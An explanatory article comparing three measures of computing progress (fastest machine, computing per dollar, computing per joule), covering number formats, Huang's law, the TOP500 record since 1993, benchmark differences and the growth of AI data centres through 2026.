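# Fastest machine, computing per dollar and computing per joule: three measures of computing progress and why they diverge

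## Three ways to measure computing progress

Computing progress is the growth in how much calculation machines can do. It is commonly measured in three ways: by the speed of the fastest single machine, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and the number of calculations done per joule of energy. All three have risen enormously since the first electronic computers, but they have grown at different rates and slowed at different times. A forecast of the computing available to artificial intelligence (AI) therefore depends on which measure the forecaster extrapolates.

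Records of the fastest machines can differ depending on which machines they include. The TOP500 is a twice-yearly list, running since 1993, of the 500 fastest computers whose owners submit them. TOP500 (2026) reported that its ten leading systems did not change between June and November 2026. AI data centres kept growing through the same months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images and building permits, put the record at the end of May at about 760,000 H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the AI computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In November the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.112 million by Epoch AI's count, an increase of nearly half in under six months. Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), gives 1.5 million for the same site, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but either figure is a new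 record. Someone who followed only the TOP500 would have seen no growth in the largest machines.

### Operations, number formats and speed

Computers store fractions and very large or small numbers as floating-point numbers, a version of scientific notation with a sign, a string of digits, and an exponent that places the point. One addition or multiplication of these numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOPs measure the amount of computing done, and FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures its speed. Press reports usually write the rate as FLOPS, which is easy to mistake for the plural of FLOP.

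According to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, training OpenAI's language model GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the first Colossus site could in theory run at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025. At that rate, Colossus would need about 105,000 seconds, or 29 hours, to do as many operations as GPT-4's training took. This assumes every chip runs at full speed throughout, which never happens in practice. A teraFLOP/s is 10¹² operations per second, a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸.

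Operations differ in the precision of the numbers they use. A number format fixes how many bits (ones and zeros) represent each number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) explains that the 32-bit format, FP32, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits, enough for about seven in decimal. FP64 has twice as many bits and gives about sixteen digits, FP16 gives about three, and FP8 and FP4 are less precise still. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry, memory and energy, so a chip of a given size can do more of it per second.

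Whether the coarser result is good enough depends on the job. AI consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) describes this work as tolerating low precision without much loss of accuracy, while many scientific simulations still need FP64. A speed quoted without its format therefore means very little. Lux, a machine that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States opened in November 2026, is rated at 317 petaFLOP/s in FP64, 20 exaFLOP/s in FP8 and 40 exaFLOP/s in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The highest rating is about 126 times the lowest, on the same hardware.

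All three of those figures are peak performance, the theoretical maximum on a specification sheet. A whole machine's peak is usually the advertised maximum of one chip multiplied by the number of chips. Measured performance is the speed a machine reaches when it runs a standard test program, called a benchmark. The TOP500 ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a huge system of linear equations in FP64. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports an HPL score of 220.79 petaFLOP/s for Lux, which is 70% of the machine's FP64 peak. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list, reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s, or 80% of its 2.736 exaFLOP/s peak, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026).

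A computer's measured speed depends on the kind of problem it is solving. HPL suits modern chips very well because it keeps their arithmetic units busy with data already stored nearby. The High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark accesses memory in irregular patterns that more closely resemble those of many scientific programs. LineShine ranked first on both benchmarks, but its HPCG speed of 22 petaFLOP/s was 1% of its HPL speed.

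### Watts and joules

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. Utilities bill for energy in kilowatt-hours, each equal to 3.6 million joules. Engineers quote a computer's efficiency in FLOP/s per watt, while physicists and forecasters often prefer FLOP per joule. The two are the same quantity, because dividing operations per second by joules per second cancels the seconds.

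LineShine, for example, draws about 42.2 megawatts while running HPL. Dividing its speed of 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 42.2 × 10⁶ watts gives roughly 52 billion FLOP/s per watt, in line with the 52.07 billion that IT-Online reports. In an hour, it completes 7.9 × 10²¹ operations and uses 1.5 × 10¹¹ joules, which is also about 52 billion operations per joule. The ratio would be the same over a day or a year.

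The largest AI site in November 2026, which Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana, for the AI company Anthropic, had 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing equipment, about 25 times LineShine's draw. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads typically add another 20–50% at such sites.

### The three measures

Frontier performance is the FLOP/s of the largest single machine at a given date. The definition of a single machine is partly a convention. Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one contiguous campus that can support training large models, while Epoch AI can count buildings several kilometres apart as one data centre.

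Price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price. Dongarra and colleagues list Nvidia's H200 chip at 989 teraFLOP/s in FP16, and Epoch AI takes $26,000 as a representative 2025 price for it and the similar H100, so a dollar bought about 38 billion FLOP/s of peak speed. Our World in Data computes its series the same way, but in FP32 and inflation-adjusted dollars, and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. FLOP/s per watt is the same as FLOP per joule, because a watt is a joule per second, but FLOP/s per dollar remains a rate. The number of operations a buyer gets per dollar therefore depends on how long the chip stays in service and how heavily it is used. An H200 running at peak speed for four years would complete about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, or half that if it stood idle half the time.

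Energy efficiency is the number of FLOP a machine performs per joule. The Green500 ranks the TOP500's machines by it, again using HPL, and the order can differ from the ranking by speed. LineShine is faster than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced from first place on the TOP500, but less efficient, at 52.07 billion FLOP per joule against 60.94 billion. Among AI sites, Colossus 2 has more computing capacity than New Carlisle despite having less power capacity, because it gets about 1,175 H100-equivalents out of each megawatt and New Carlisle gets about 790.

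Progress on all three measures is often called Moore's law, which is a narrower claim. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components that manufacturers could most economically put on one chip was doubling every year; in 1975 he revised the pace to about every two years. The law describes how many transistors fit on a chip, but frontier performance also depends on how many chips are wired together. The law bears on price-performance through the cost of making a transistor, but price-performance also depends on how designers use the transistors and what margin the seller adds. Energy efficiency also depends on how much energy each transistor uses.

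Computing performance and transistor density have improved at different rates. Dongarra and colleagues compared transistor density with the TOP500 and Green500 from 2013 onwards and found that both lists had improved much faster. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, tracked Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, from the mid-2000s through 2025. Speed per chip doubled every 1.43 years in FP16 and every 1.67 years in FP32, faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. In FP64 it doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, slower than Moore's law, depending on which chips they included.

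### Growth factors and doubling times

All of these quantities grow roughly exponentially, meaning that they multiply by about the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Some authors report the factor per year and others the doubling time, so a reader has to convert. If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, its doubling time in years is

*T* = ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going the other way, *g* = 2^(1/*T*).

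Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 45% a year since 2023, not adjusted for inflation, so *g* is 1.45. Performance per dollar that starts at 1 reaches 1.45 after one year and 2.10 after two, so it doubles shortly before the end of the second year. The formula gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.372 = 1.87 years. Dividing 100 by 45 gives 2.2 years, which is too long because it ignores that the second year's growth starts from a larger base.

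Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a multiplication. Researchers usually estimate a growth rate by fitting such a line to scattered points. By this measure, a trend slows when the yearly growth factor falls, even if that year's absolute gain is the largest ever. The fitted rate is an average, so it can hide large changes in growth. Epoch AI's figure looks steady, but the series behind it barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year.

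### What a denominator assumes

Price-performance and energy efficiency are ratios of computing to a resource, so a forecast based on either multiplies the expected amount of that resource by the computing each unit provides. A forecast based on price-performance needs a budget, and one based on energy efficiency needs an amount of power. By choosing one of these measures, the forecaster assumes that its resource is scarce and that everything else will be available in whatever quantity the project needs.

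Pilz and colleagues project that, if past trends hold, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will run at 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in FP16, contain $200 billion of hardware and need 9 gigawatts. That is 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar and about 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. A company that raised the full $200 billion but could obtain only 4.5 gigawatts could power only half of its chips. A forecast based on computing per dollar would still give 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, while one based on computing per joule would correctly give half that. Power would be the binding constraint, meaning that more power would allow more computing but more money would not. With 9 gigawatts but only $100 billion, money would be the binding constraint and the per-dollar forecast would be correct.

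Builders can partly trade one resource for the other, since extra money can buy more efficient chips. The smaller of the two answers is therefore a first approximation, but it is still a much better guide than either answer alone.

Frontier performance is not measured per dollar or per joule, so extrapolating it requires a different assumption, that budgets, power supplies and chip production will keep rising as they have. Pilz and colleagues estimate that for the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and early 2025, hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 and power needs doubled each year. A forecast to 2030 therefore depends as much on what companies will be willing and able to spend as on what engineers will achieve.

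The table below gives one headline rate for each measure, but the rates are not strictly comparable. Pilz and colleagues fitted their trends to the 57 systems in their dataset that ranked among the world's ten largest when they began operating. The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of global AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI's price figure covers a shorter and later period and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. It also counts bit-operations (operations multiplied by the number of bits in the format), so that a move to shorter numbers does not by itself count as progress. The period also affects the rate. Dividing the growth in performance by the growth in cost among Pilz and colleagues' supercomputers implies that price-performance grew only about 1.3 times a year from 2019, against Epoch AI's 1.49 since 2023. All three rates are based on peak performance. If each held for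 a decade, which is uncertain, frontier performance would multiply by about 9,500, price-performance by 54 and energy efficiency by 19.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier performance (leading AI supercomputers, FP16) | ×2.5 | 9 months | 2019 to early 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Price-performance (AI chips sold, bit-operations per second per constant 2025 dollar) | ×1.49 | 1.7 years | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
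| Energy efficiency (leading AI supercomputers, FP16) | ×1.34 | 2.4 years | 2019 to early 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |

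## Which calculations are counted

A machine's speed, its speed per dollar and its speed per watt all have FLOP/s as their numerator, so the choice of which operations to count affects all three. Slides on deep-learning hardware from ACM, a computing society, list Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, at 156 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion on 16-bit floating-point numbers, 624 trillion on 8-bit integers and 1,248 trillion on 4-bit integers. An option called sparsity, which doubles the advertised speed when half the data are zeros, raises the last figure to 2,496 trillion, 16 times the first. The chip's price and its 400-watt power rating stay the same, so its price-performance and energy efficiency also vary by a factor of 16.

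The choice of number format affects growth rates because chip designers have improved performance in some formats much faster than in others, and some well-known trend lines switch formats partway along. A constant ratio between formats would cancel when a forecaster divided one year's figure by another's in the same format.

### Growth in each number format

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a separate exponential trend to the peak speeds of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in each format. The last column of the table shows how much faster chips would be after ten years at each rate.

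| Format counted | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62.3% | 1.43 years | ×127 |
| FP32 | 51.4% | 1.67 years | ×63 |
| FP64, GPUs with many FP64 units | 40.1% | 2.05 years | ×29 |
| FP64, GPUs with few FP64 units | 20.1% | 3.79 years | ×6 |

Growth in price-performance varies similarly by number format. Speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year in FP16 and 31.3% in FP32, but by only 4.9% in FP64 on the GPUs with few FP64 units, a doubling time of 14 years.

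The FP64 trend also hides a decline at Nvidia, whose FP64 speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, while its FP16 speed has kept rising. FP64 and FP16 circuits compete for space on the chip, and Nvidia has given more of that space to AI. It did so for commercial reasons, not because of a physical limit. AMD's best GPU of 2025 was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in FP64 and slightly faster in FP16 as well. Nvidia's newer chips would have run a physicist's FP64 simulations more slowly than the H100, in the same years that AI companies saw some of the fastest progress on record.

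The 62.3% FP16 rate includes a one-time gain from moving to shorter numbers, so it may overstate future growth. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for the earlier chips. This is reasonable for measuring past progress, since those chips had to handle 16-bit numbers with their 32-bit units.

### Matrix units and sparsity

Another one-time gain came from Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplying units that Nvidia introduced in 2017. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while a first-generation Tensor Core multiplied two 4×4 tables of FP16 numbers. The result has 16 entries, each the sum of four products, so one step contains 64 multiply-and-add pairs, or 128 FLOP. A processor uses energy and circuitry to fetch and organise every instruction, so it needs less of both per calculation when a single instruction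 covers 64 pairs.

AI programs consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so they run faster on Tensor Cores. Programs that do something else leave the Tensor Cores idle and run at the speed of the ordinary cores. Analysts have to decide whether to put both speeds in one series. Del Sozzo and colleagues do, because the two kinds of core compete for the same chip area. Two earlier studies by Epoch AI kept them separate and covered a wider mix of chips. They found growth of only 36% a year in FP16 and 28% in FP32.

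Counting the speedup from sparsity is more doubtful. Since 2020, Nvidia's Tensor Cores have been able to skip multiplications by zero if at least two of every four consecutive values are zeros. Nvidia then advertises twice the speed, in effect counting operations that the chip never performs. Including sparsity raises the annual growth rate by about ten percentage points, to 73% in FP16. Only users whose data fit this pattern get the doubling, so it belongs in a separate series, if anywhere.

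### Huang's law

Huang's law, the most dramatic claim about GPU progress, combines all of these gains. According to the law, the AI performance of a single GPU doubles every year, or grows about a thousandfold in a decade. It is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Merritt (2023), in *Heeding Huang's Law*, credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with the name.

In his 2023 Hot Chips talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally broke the thousandfold gain into its parts. According to his slides, the K20X of 2012 did 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 4,000 trillion. The K20X figure counts 32-bit operations, while the H100 figure counts 8-bit operations with sparsity. Better number formats contributed a factor of about 16, complex instructions such as those for Tensor Cores 12.5, sparsity 2, and smaller transistors only 2.5.

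Without the factor of 16 for number formats, Dally's gain is about 62-fold in ten years, or 51% a year. This almost exactly matches the FP32 rate in the table above, but partly by luck, because the 62-fold gain still includes the doubling from sparsity.

Nvidia has since updated the claim. In later slides from the National Academies, a US scientific body, Dally counts 4-bit numbers on the newer B200 chip and reaches a 5,000-fold increase in 12 years. At the COMPUTEX trade show in 2024, Nvidia compared the P100 of 2016, at 19 teraFLOP/s in FP16, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 teraFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues convert this thousandfold increase over eight years to growth of 138% a year, a doubling time of 0.8 years.

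Two adjustments put the COMPUTEX comparison on an equal footing. Removing sparsity halves the B200's figure to 10,000. Going back from FP4 to FP16 doubles the number of bits twice, and each doubling roughly halves the speed, which leaves 2,500. The gain is then about 130-fold, or 84% a year. This is still faster than the 62% in the table, mainly because the comparison starts with the P100, the last generation before Tensor Cores brought a large jump.

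Del Sozzo and colleagues object that bit-widths cannot keep shrinking, so a trend that includes the shrinkage is a bad guide to the future. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Another fourfold cut, like the one from FP16 to FP4, would leave one-bit numbers, which can take only two values and cannot be shortened further.

One reply is that users of AI want a working model and don't care how many bits its numbers use. If a model gives equally good answers in FP8 and FP16, a chip that runs FP8 twice as fast does twice the useful work. Shorter numbers also take less time to move, which matters because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. According to StatNano (2023), Dally called better number representation the biggest gain of all. He works for the company that sells the chips, but the reasoning holds wherever shorter numbers don't reduce the model's quality.

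Whether that condition holds depends on the use. Running a finished model usually tolerates coarser numbers than training one, so an FP4 speed may be the right figure for a chatbot service but not for a training run. The reply supports Huang's law only as a record of what happened, and is not evidence that number formats will contribute as much in the next decade.

### Bit-operations and H100-equivalents

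Confusion over number formats gets worse outside the specialist literature. *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives the country's "intelligent computing" capacity as 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026. All the machines on the November TOP500 add up to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The Chinese figure is 132 times larger, but this does not mean China has 132 times the computing power of the whole list, because the TOP500 total is in FP64 and the Chinese figure, as Global Times notes, counts something else.

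One attempt at a common unit is the bit-operation, in which Epoch AI measures price-performance:

bit-operations per second = FLOP/s × bits per number

The A100's four ratings, in trillions of operations per second, all give 4,992 when multiplied by the bit length of the operation (156 × 32, 312 × 16, 624 × 8 and 1,248 × 4).

US export rules call this quantity Total Processing Performance. The first rule, in October 2022, restricted sales to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 and also had fast enough connections to other chips. The A100 only just met the performance threshold. The rules count only dense operations, so sparsity does not raise the score. By the same measure, Epoch AI rates Nvidia's GB300 chip at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. Nvidia's own comparison gave a thousandfold gain from the P100 to the B200, which is older and slower than the GB300.

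Counting bit-operations is clearly better than counting mixed FLOP/s, but it removes only part of the effect of number formats. Dally attributes a 16-fold gain to the fourfold cut from 32 bits to 8. The gain is larger than the cut because the circuitry needed to multiply two numbers shrinks with roughly the square of their length. Counting bit-operations removes one factor of four but leaves the other in the series, as if that gain could be repeated indefinitely.

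A score that multiplies speed by the number of bits can still depend on the format. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, but Nvidia's B300 of 2025 does 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 14,000 trillion in FP4, more than three times as many. It therefore scores 36,000 in FP8 and 56,000 in FP4. Export rules use the highest score. The H200, which the United States cleared for approved foreign customers in December 2025, scores about 15,800, so the B300 is 3.5 times as powerful by the official method and 2.3 times as powerful for a buyer who works in FP8.

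A count of bit-operations also leaves out the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, which contained essentially the same chips as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. Their bit-operations still exceeded the threshold, but Nvidia could legally sell them until regulators tightened the rule in 2023.

H100-equivalents have the same problems, though the unit is easy to picture and gives one total for a site that holds several kinds of chip. The total depends on the measure chosen to compare the chips. A building with 100,000 B300s holds about 354,000 H100-equivalents by the highest bit-operation score, and about 228,000 if the comparison uses FP8. In FP64 it would hold fewer than 100,000, since the B300 is slower than the H100 at that work. Two estimates of the same site can therefore differ by half even when they are based on the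 same chips.

### Three benchmarks on the same machines

All the figures so far are peak speeds, which are calculated from a clock rate that a GPU can sustain only briefly before it overheats. Benchmarks measure speed instead, but their designers must choose which calculations matter. HPL solves dense equations, which have few zeros, while HPCG solves sparse ones, in which nearly all the entries are zeros and memory limits the speed. HPL-MxP is a mixed-precision version of HPL.

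*HPL-MxP benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2026) describes the mixed-precision test, in which a machine solves *Ax* = *b* for *x*, where *A* is a huge table of numbers. The machine first uses fast low-precision arithmetic to split *A* into two triangular tables, *L* and *U*, which give a rough answer, *x*₀. It then computes the error *r* = *b* − *Ax*₀ in higher precision, uses *L* and *U* to help find a correction *d* that satisfies *Ad* = *r*, and adds it to get *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *d*. It repeats the correction until the answer is as accurate as an FP64 calculation would give.

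The trick works because splitting the table takes about ⅔*n*³ operations for *n* unknowns, while a round of correction takes only a few times *n*². With ten million unknowns, splitting the table is more than a million times as much work as one correction, so the machine does almost all the work at low precision. The score is the operation count of the ordinary FP64 method divided by the time taken, so it measures how fast the machine solves the problem, not how many FP64 operations it performs.

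The benchmarks rank the same machines differently. The scores below come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), with each machine's rank in brackets.

| Machine | HPL, exaFLOP/s | HPCG, petaFLOP/s | HPL-MxP, exaFLOP/s | HPL-MxP relative to HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 (1st) | 22.00 (1st) | 7.92 (4th) | ×3.6 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 (2nd) | 17.41 (2nd) | 16.7 (1st) | ×9.2 |
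| Frontier | 1.353 (3rd) | 14.05 (4th) | 11.4 (3rd) | ×8.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 (4th) | 5.61 (6th) | 11.6 (2nd) | ×11.5 |

LineShine is about a fifth faster than El Capitan on HPL but half as fast on HPL-MxP, because it uses only general-purpose processors (CPUs), without GPUs or other accelerators for low-precision work. Dongarra (2026) gives LineShine's peak speed per node as 120.6 teraFLOP/s in FP64 and 241.2 in FP32, so halving the bits only doubles the speed. El Capitan's chips include AMD accelerators with dedicated matrix units.

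The choice of benchmark also affects energy efficiency. On HPL, El Capitan does 17% more operations per joule than LineShine. If we assume that each machine draws about as much power on HPL-MxP as on HPL, El Capitan's advantage on HPL-MxP is threefold.

CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia B200 chips, was 21st on HPL in June 2026, with a sixteenth of LineShine's speed. Mixed precision made it 24.4 times as fast, the largest gain on the list, and brought it to more than 40% of LineShine's speed on HPL-MxP.

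The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ranked ninth on HPL, at less than half Aurora's speed, but third on HPCG, where it was nearly three times as fast as Aurora. In HPCG's own results from November 2025, Fugaku reached 3.0% of its theoretical peak and Aurora reached 0.3%.

The percentages are tiny because processors calculate far faster than memory can supply numbers. Each LineShine processor has a peak of 60.3 trillion FP64 operations per second, and its fast memory delivers about 4 trillion bytes per second. An FP64 number takes up eight bytes, so about 0.5 trillion numbers arrive each second, one for every 120 operations the processor could do. HPL reuses each number many times, but a sparse problem typically needs one multiplication and one addition for each matrix entry, which would keep the processor under 2% of its peak even if nothing else slowed it down. LineShine's HPCG score is 0.8%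 of its peak.

For programs of this kind, the relevant numerator is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it grew by 22.6% a year on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, doubling every 3.4 years, while FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years. AI models depend less on memory than HPCG does, but it can still limit them, and any program that has to wait for its data can use a smaller share of a GPU's advertised speed each year.

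## The fastest machine: the TOP500 record since 1993

The TOP500 is the longest consistent record of frontier performance. It has used the same benchmark since June 1993 and counts only FP64 operations, so it is not affected by the switches to shorter number formats that inflate Huang's law. Its first leader, the CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ran at 59.7 gigaFLOP/s (billion operations per second). LineShine, the leader in 2026, is about 37 million times as fast. Growth averaged 70% a year over those 33 years, but it was much faster than that for the first twenty years and much slower afterwards.

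### How a machine gets onto the list

The list grew out of a conference in Mannheim, Germany, where the computer scientist Hans Meuer presented yearly counts of the world's supercomputers. The counts stopped being meaningful in the late 1980s, when new firms began selling smaller and very different machines. Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier tried other methods for two years, then settled on ranking a fixed number of machines by measured speed (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015, *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*). Fixing the number avoids the need to define a supercomputer. The 500th machine of November 2026 is about 48,000 times as fast as the CM-5.

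The TOP500's founders chose the Linpack benchmark, of which HPL is the modern version, largely because results were already published for most of the machines they wanted to rank. A rival set of tests resembled real scientific programs more closely but would have covered at most 40% of the machines.

To enter the list, a machine's owner runs HPL and submits the result for the June or November edition. The score is the standard operation count for solving *n* equations, about ⅔*n*³, divided by the running time. A machine that solved 20 million equations in an hour would be credited with 5.3 × 10²¹ operations and score 1.48 exaFLOP/s. Because the operations are not counted during the run, a method that needed fewer of them would inflate the score. The TOP500 (2026) rules therefore forbid such methods, along with the mixed-precision method that HPL-MxP allows.

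The organisers also reject machines assembled only to score well on Linpack. They check a random sample of entries by asking whoever supplied the data to put them in touch with the site. These checks are fairly light, and *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) describes the scores as self-reported with almost no independent verification.

LineShine is currently first because the TOP500 ranks machines by measured speed on the HPL benchmark. El Capitan would narrowly lead a ranking by theoretical peak, but LineShine reaches a larger share of its peak on HPL.

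### Three series from one list

Charts of the TOP500 usually show the speed of the No. 1 machine, the speed of the No. 500 machine (the entry level), and the sum of all 500 speeds. In November 2026 the entry level was 2.857 petaFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware. Some charts show the average instead of the sum, but the growth rate is the same.

The No. 1 series moves in steps because it depends on a single machine. The lead changed hands in only 22 of the 67 updates since the first list, and between changes the series stays flat unless the owner upgrades or retunes the leader. Japan's Earth Simulator arrived in June 2002 at almost five times the speed of its predecessor and led five lists in a row. Three upgrades raised IBM's BlueGene/L from 70.72 to 478.2 teraFLOP/s during its three years at the top.

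The table lists every machine that has ranked No. 1, with scores from TOP500's history of the list and *Fastest supercomputer by year*. Each score is from the first list the machine topped, except Fugaku's, which is its highest from 2020.

| Machine | Country | First at No. 1 | Lists at No. 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | United States | June 1993 | 1 | 59.7 gigaFLOP/s |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel | Japan | Nov 1993 | 4 | 124.2 gigaFLOP/s |
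| Paragon | United States | June 1994 | 1 | 143.4 gigaFLOP/s |
| SR2201 | Japan | June 1996 | 1 | 232.4 gigaFLOP/s |
| CP-PACS | Japan | Nov 1996 | 1 | 368.2 gigaFLOP/s |
| ASCI Red | United States | June 1997 | 7 | 1.07 teraFLOP/s |
| ASCI White | United States | Nov 2000 | 3 | 4.94 teraFLOP/s |
| Earth Simulator | Japan | June 2002 | 5 | 35.9 teraFLOP/s |
| BlueGene/L | United States | Nov 2004 | 7 | 70.7 teraFLOP/s |
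| Roadrunner | United States | June 2008 | 3 | 1.03 petaFLOP/s |
| Jaguar | United States | Nov 2009 | 2 | 1.76 petaFLOP/s |
| Tianhe-1A | China | Nov 2010 | 1 | 2.57 petaFLOP/s |
| K computer | Japan | June 2011 | 2 | 8.16 petaFLOP/s |
| Sequoia | United States | June 2012 | 1 | 16.3 petaFLOP/s |
| Titan | United States | Nov 2012 | 1 | 17.6 petaFLOP/s |
| Tianhe-2 | China | June 2013 | 6 | 33.9 petaFLOP/s |
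| Sunway TaihuLight | China | June 2016 | 4 | 93.0 petaFLOP/s |
| Summit | United States | June 2018 | 4 | 122.3 petaFLOP/s |
| Fugaku | Japan | June 2020 | 4 | 442.0 petaFLOP/s |
| Frontier | United States | June 2022 | 5 | 1.102 exaFLOP/s |
| El Capitan | United States | Nov 2024 | 3 | 1.742 exaFLOP/s |
| LineShine | China | June 2026 | 2 | 2.198 exaFLOP/s |

The sum covers 500 machines that different owners bought at different times, so the jumps largely average out. Until about 2012, roughly 190 of the 500 were new on each list. The sum has grown less smoothly since then. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), it rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaFLOP/s between November 2025 and June 2026, and LineShine alone supplied more than half of that increase.

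### When growth slowed

From June 1993 to June 2013, when Tianhe-2 took the lead, the No. 1 machine's speed grew 94% a year, doubling about every 13 months. From then until June 2026 it grew 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months. At the earlier pace, the leader in June 2026 would have run at about 186 exaFLOP/s, 85 times the speed of LineShine, the actual leader.

Growth slowed first at the bottom of the list. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the speeds of the No. 1 and No. 500 machines and the list average all grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008. After that, the No. 500 machine's speed grew by a factor of only 1.55 a year, while growth in the average did not slow until 2013. The No. 1 machine's speed still almost doubled every year from November 2008 to November 2013.

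To explain the 2008 break, Strohmaier and colleagues split a machine's speed into the speed of each processor and the number of processors. They counted sockets, the slots that each hold one processor chip. Speed per socket grew by a factor of 1.45 a year both before and after 2008. The number of sockets per machine grew by a factor of 1.29 a year until 2008 and 1.07 a year afterwards. Together, these rates give 1.45 × 1.29 = 1.87 for the first period, close to the observed 1.91, and 1.45 × 1.07 = 1.55 for the second, equal to the observed rate. Chips kept improving as fast as before, but buyers increased the number in each machine much more slowly. Over 11 years, speed would grow about a thousandfold at the earlier overall rate and about a hundredfold at the later one.

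This analysis left out machines with GPUs or other accelerators to compare like with like. It therefore explains the slowdown among ordinary machines but doesn't explain much about leaders such as Titan and Tianhe-2, which used accelerators. Those leaders are probably why the average held up for five more years. Horst Simon, another of the list's authors, told TOP500 that he became convinced in 2012 that progress was slowing, and that he had used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to show that the list was becoming top-heavy. The CM-5 was about 150 times as fast as the 500th machine of its day. The leader was about 205 times as fast as the 500th machine in 2015 and is about 770 times as fast now.

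Growth in the entry level has kept slowing. The entry level rose from 165 teraFLOP/s in 2015 to 2.13 petaFLOP/s in June 2024 (Balci 2026, *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*), or about 33% a year. From then to November 2026 it grew about 13% a year, partly because few new machines joined the list.

Later researchers agree that growth slowed but disagree on when. Benhari and colleagues date the slowdown to the second half of 2013. Strohmaier dated it from 2017, according to HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024). Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a series that rises in steps has no obvious bend, and the choice of series moves the date by several years.

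A long-run average can hide the slowdown. Benhari and colleagues report that HPL scores doubled every 1.87 years on average, or grew by a factor of 1.45 a year, but they do not make clear whether this rate is for the No. 1 machine or the whole list. It cannot be the No. 1 machine's rate since 1993, because doubling every 1.87 years for thirty years would multiply speed by only about 67,000. The No. 1 score of 2023 was 20 million times that of June 1993, so it doubled about every 1.24 years. Between 2013 and 2023 it doubled about every 1.95 years, so the reported average describes the decade after the break reasonably well but fits the previous two decades poorly.

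The change can also be hard to see on a chart. Six years after the break, KTH's *TOP500 list* (2019), an introduction from a Swedish technical university, still described the performance curves as roughly straight on a logarithmic scale.

Growth has also been uneven since 2013. The first three rows below show annual rates calculated from four-year growth factors in Benhari and colleagues. The last row extends the series with more recent scores, and its figure for the sum covers only the period since June 2024.

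| Four years ending in November | No. 1 machine | Sum of all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ×13.2 (91% a year) | ×7.1 (63% a year) |
| 2018 | ×4.2 (43% a year) | ×4.6 (46% a year) |
| 2022 | ×7.7 (66% a year) | ×3.4 (36% a year) |
| 2026 | ×2.0 (19% a year) | ×2.4 since June 2024 (43% a year) |

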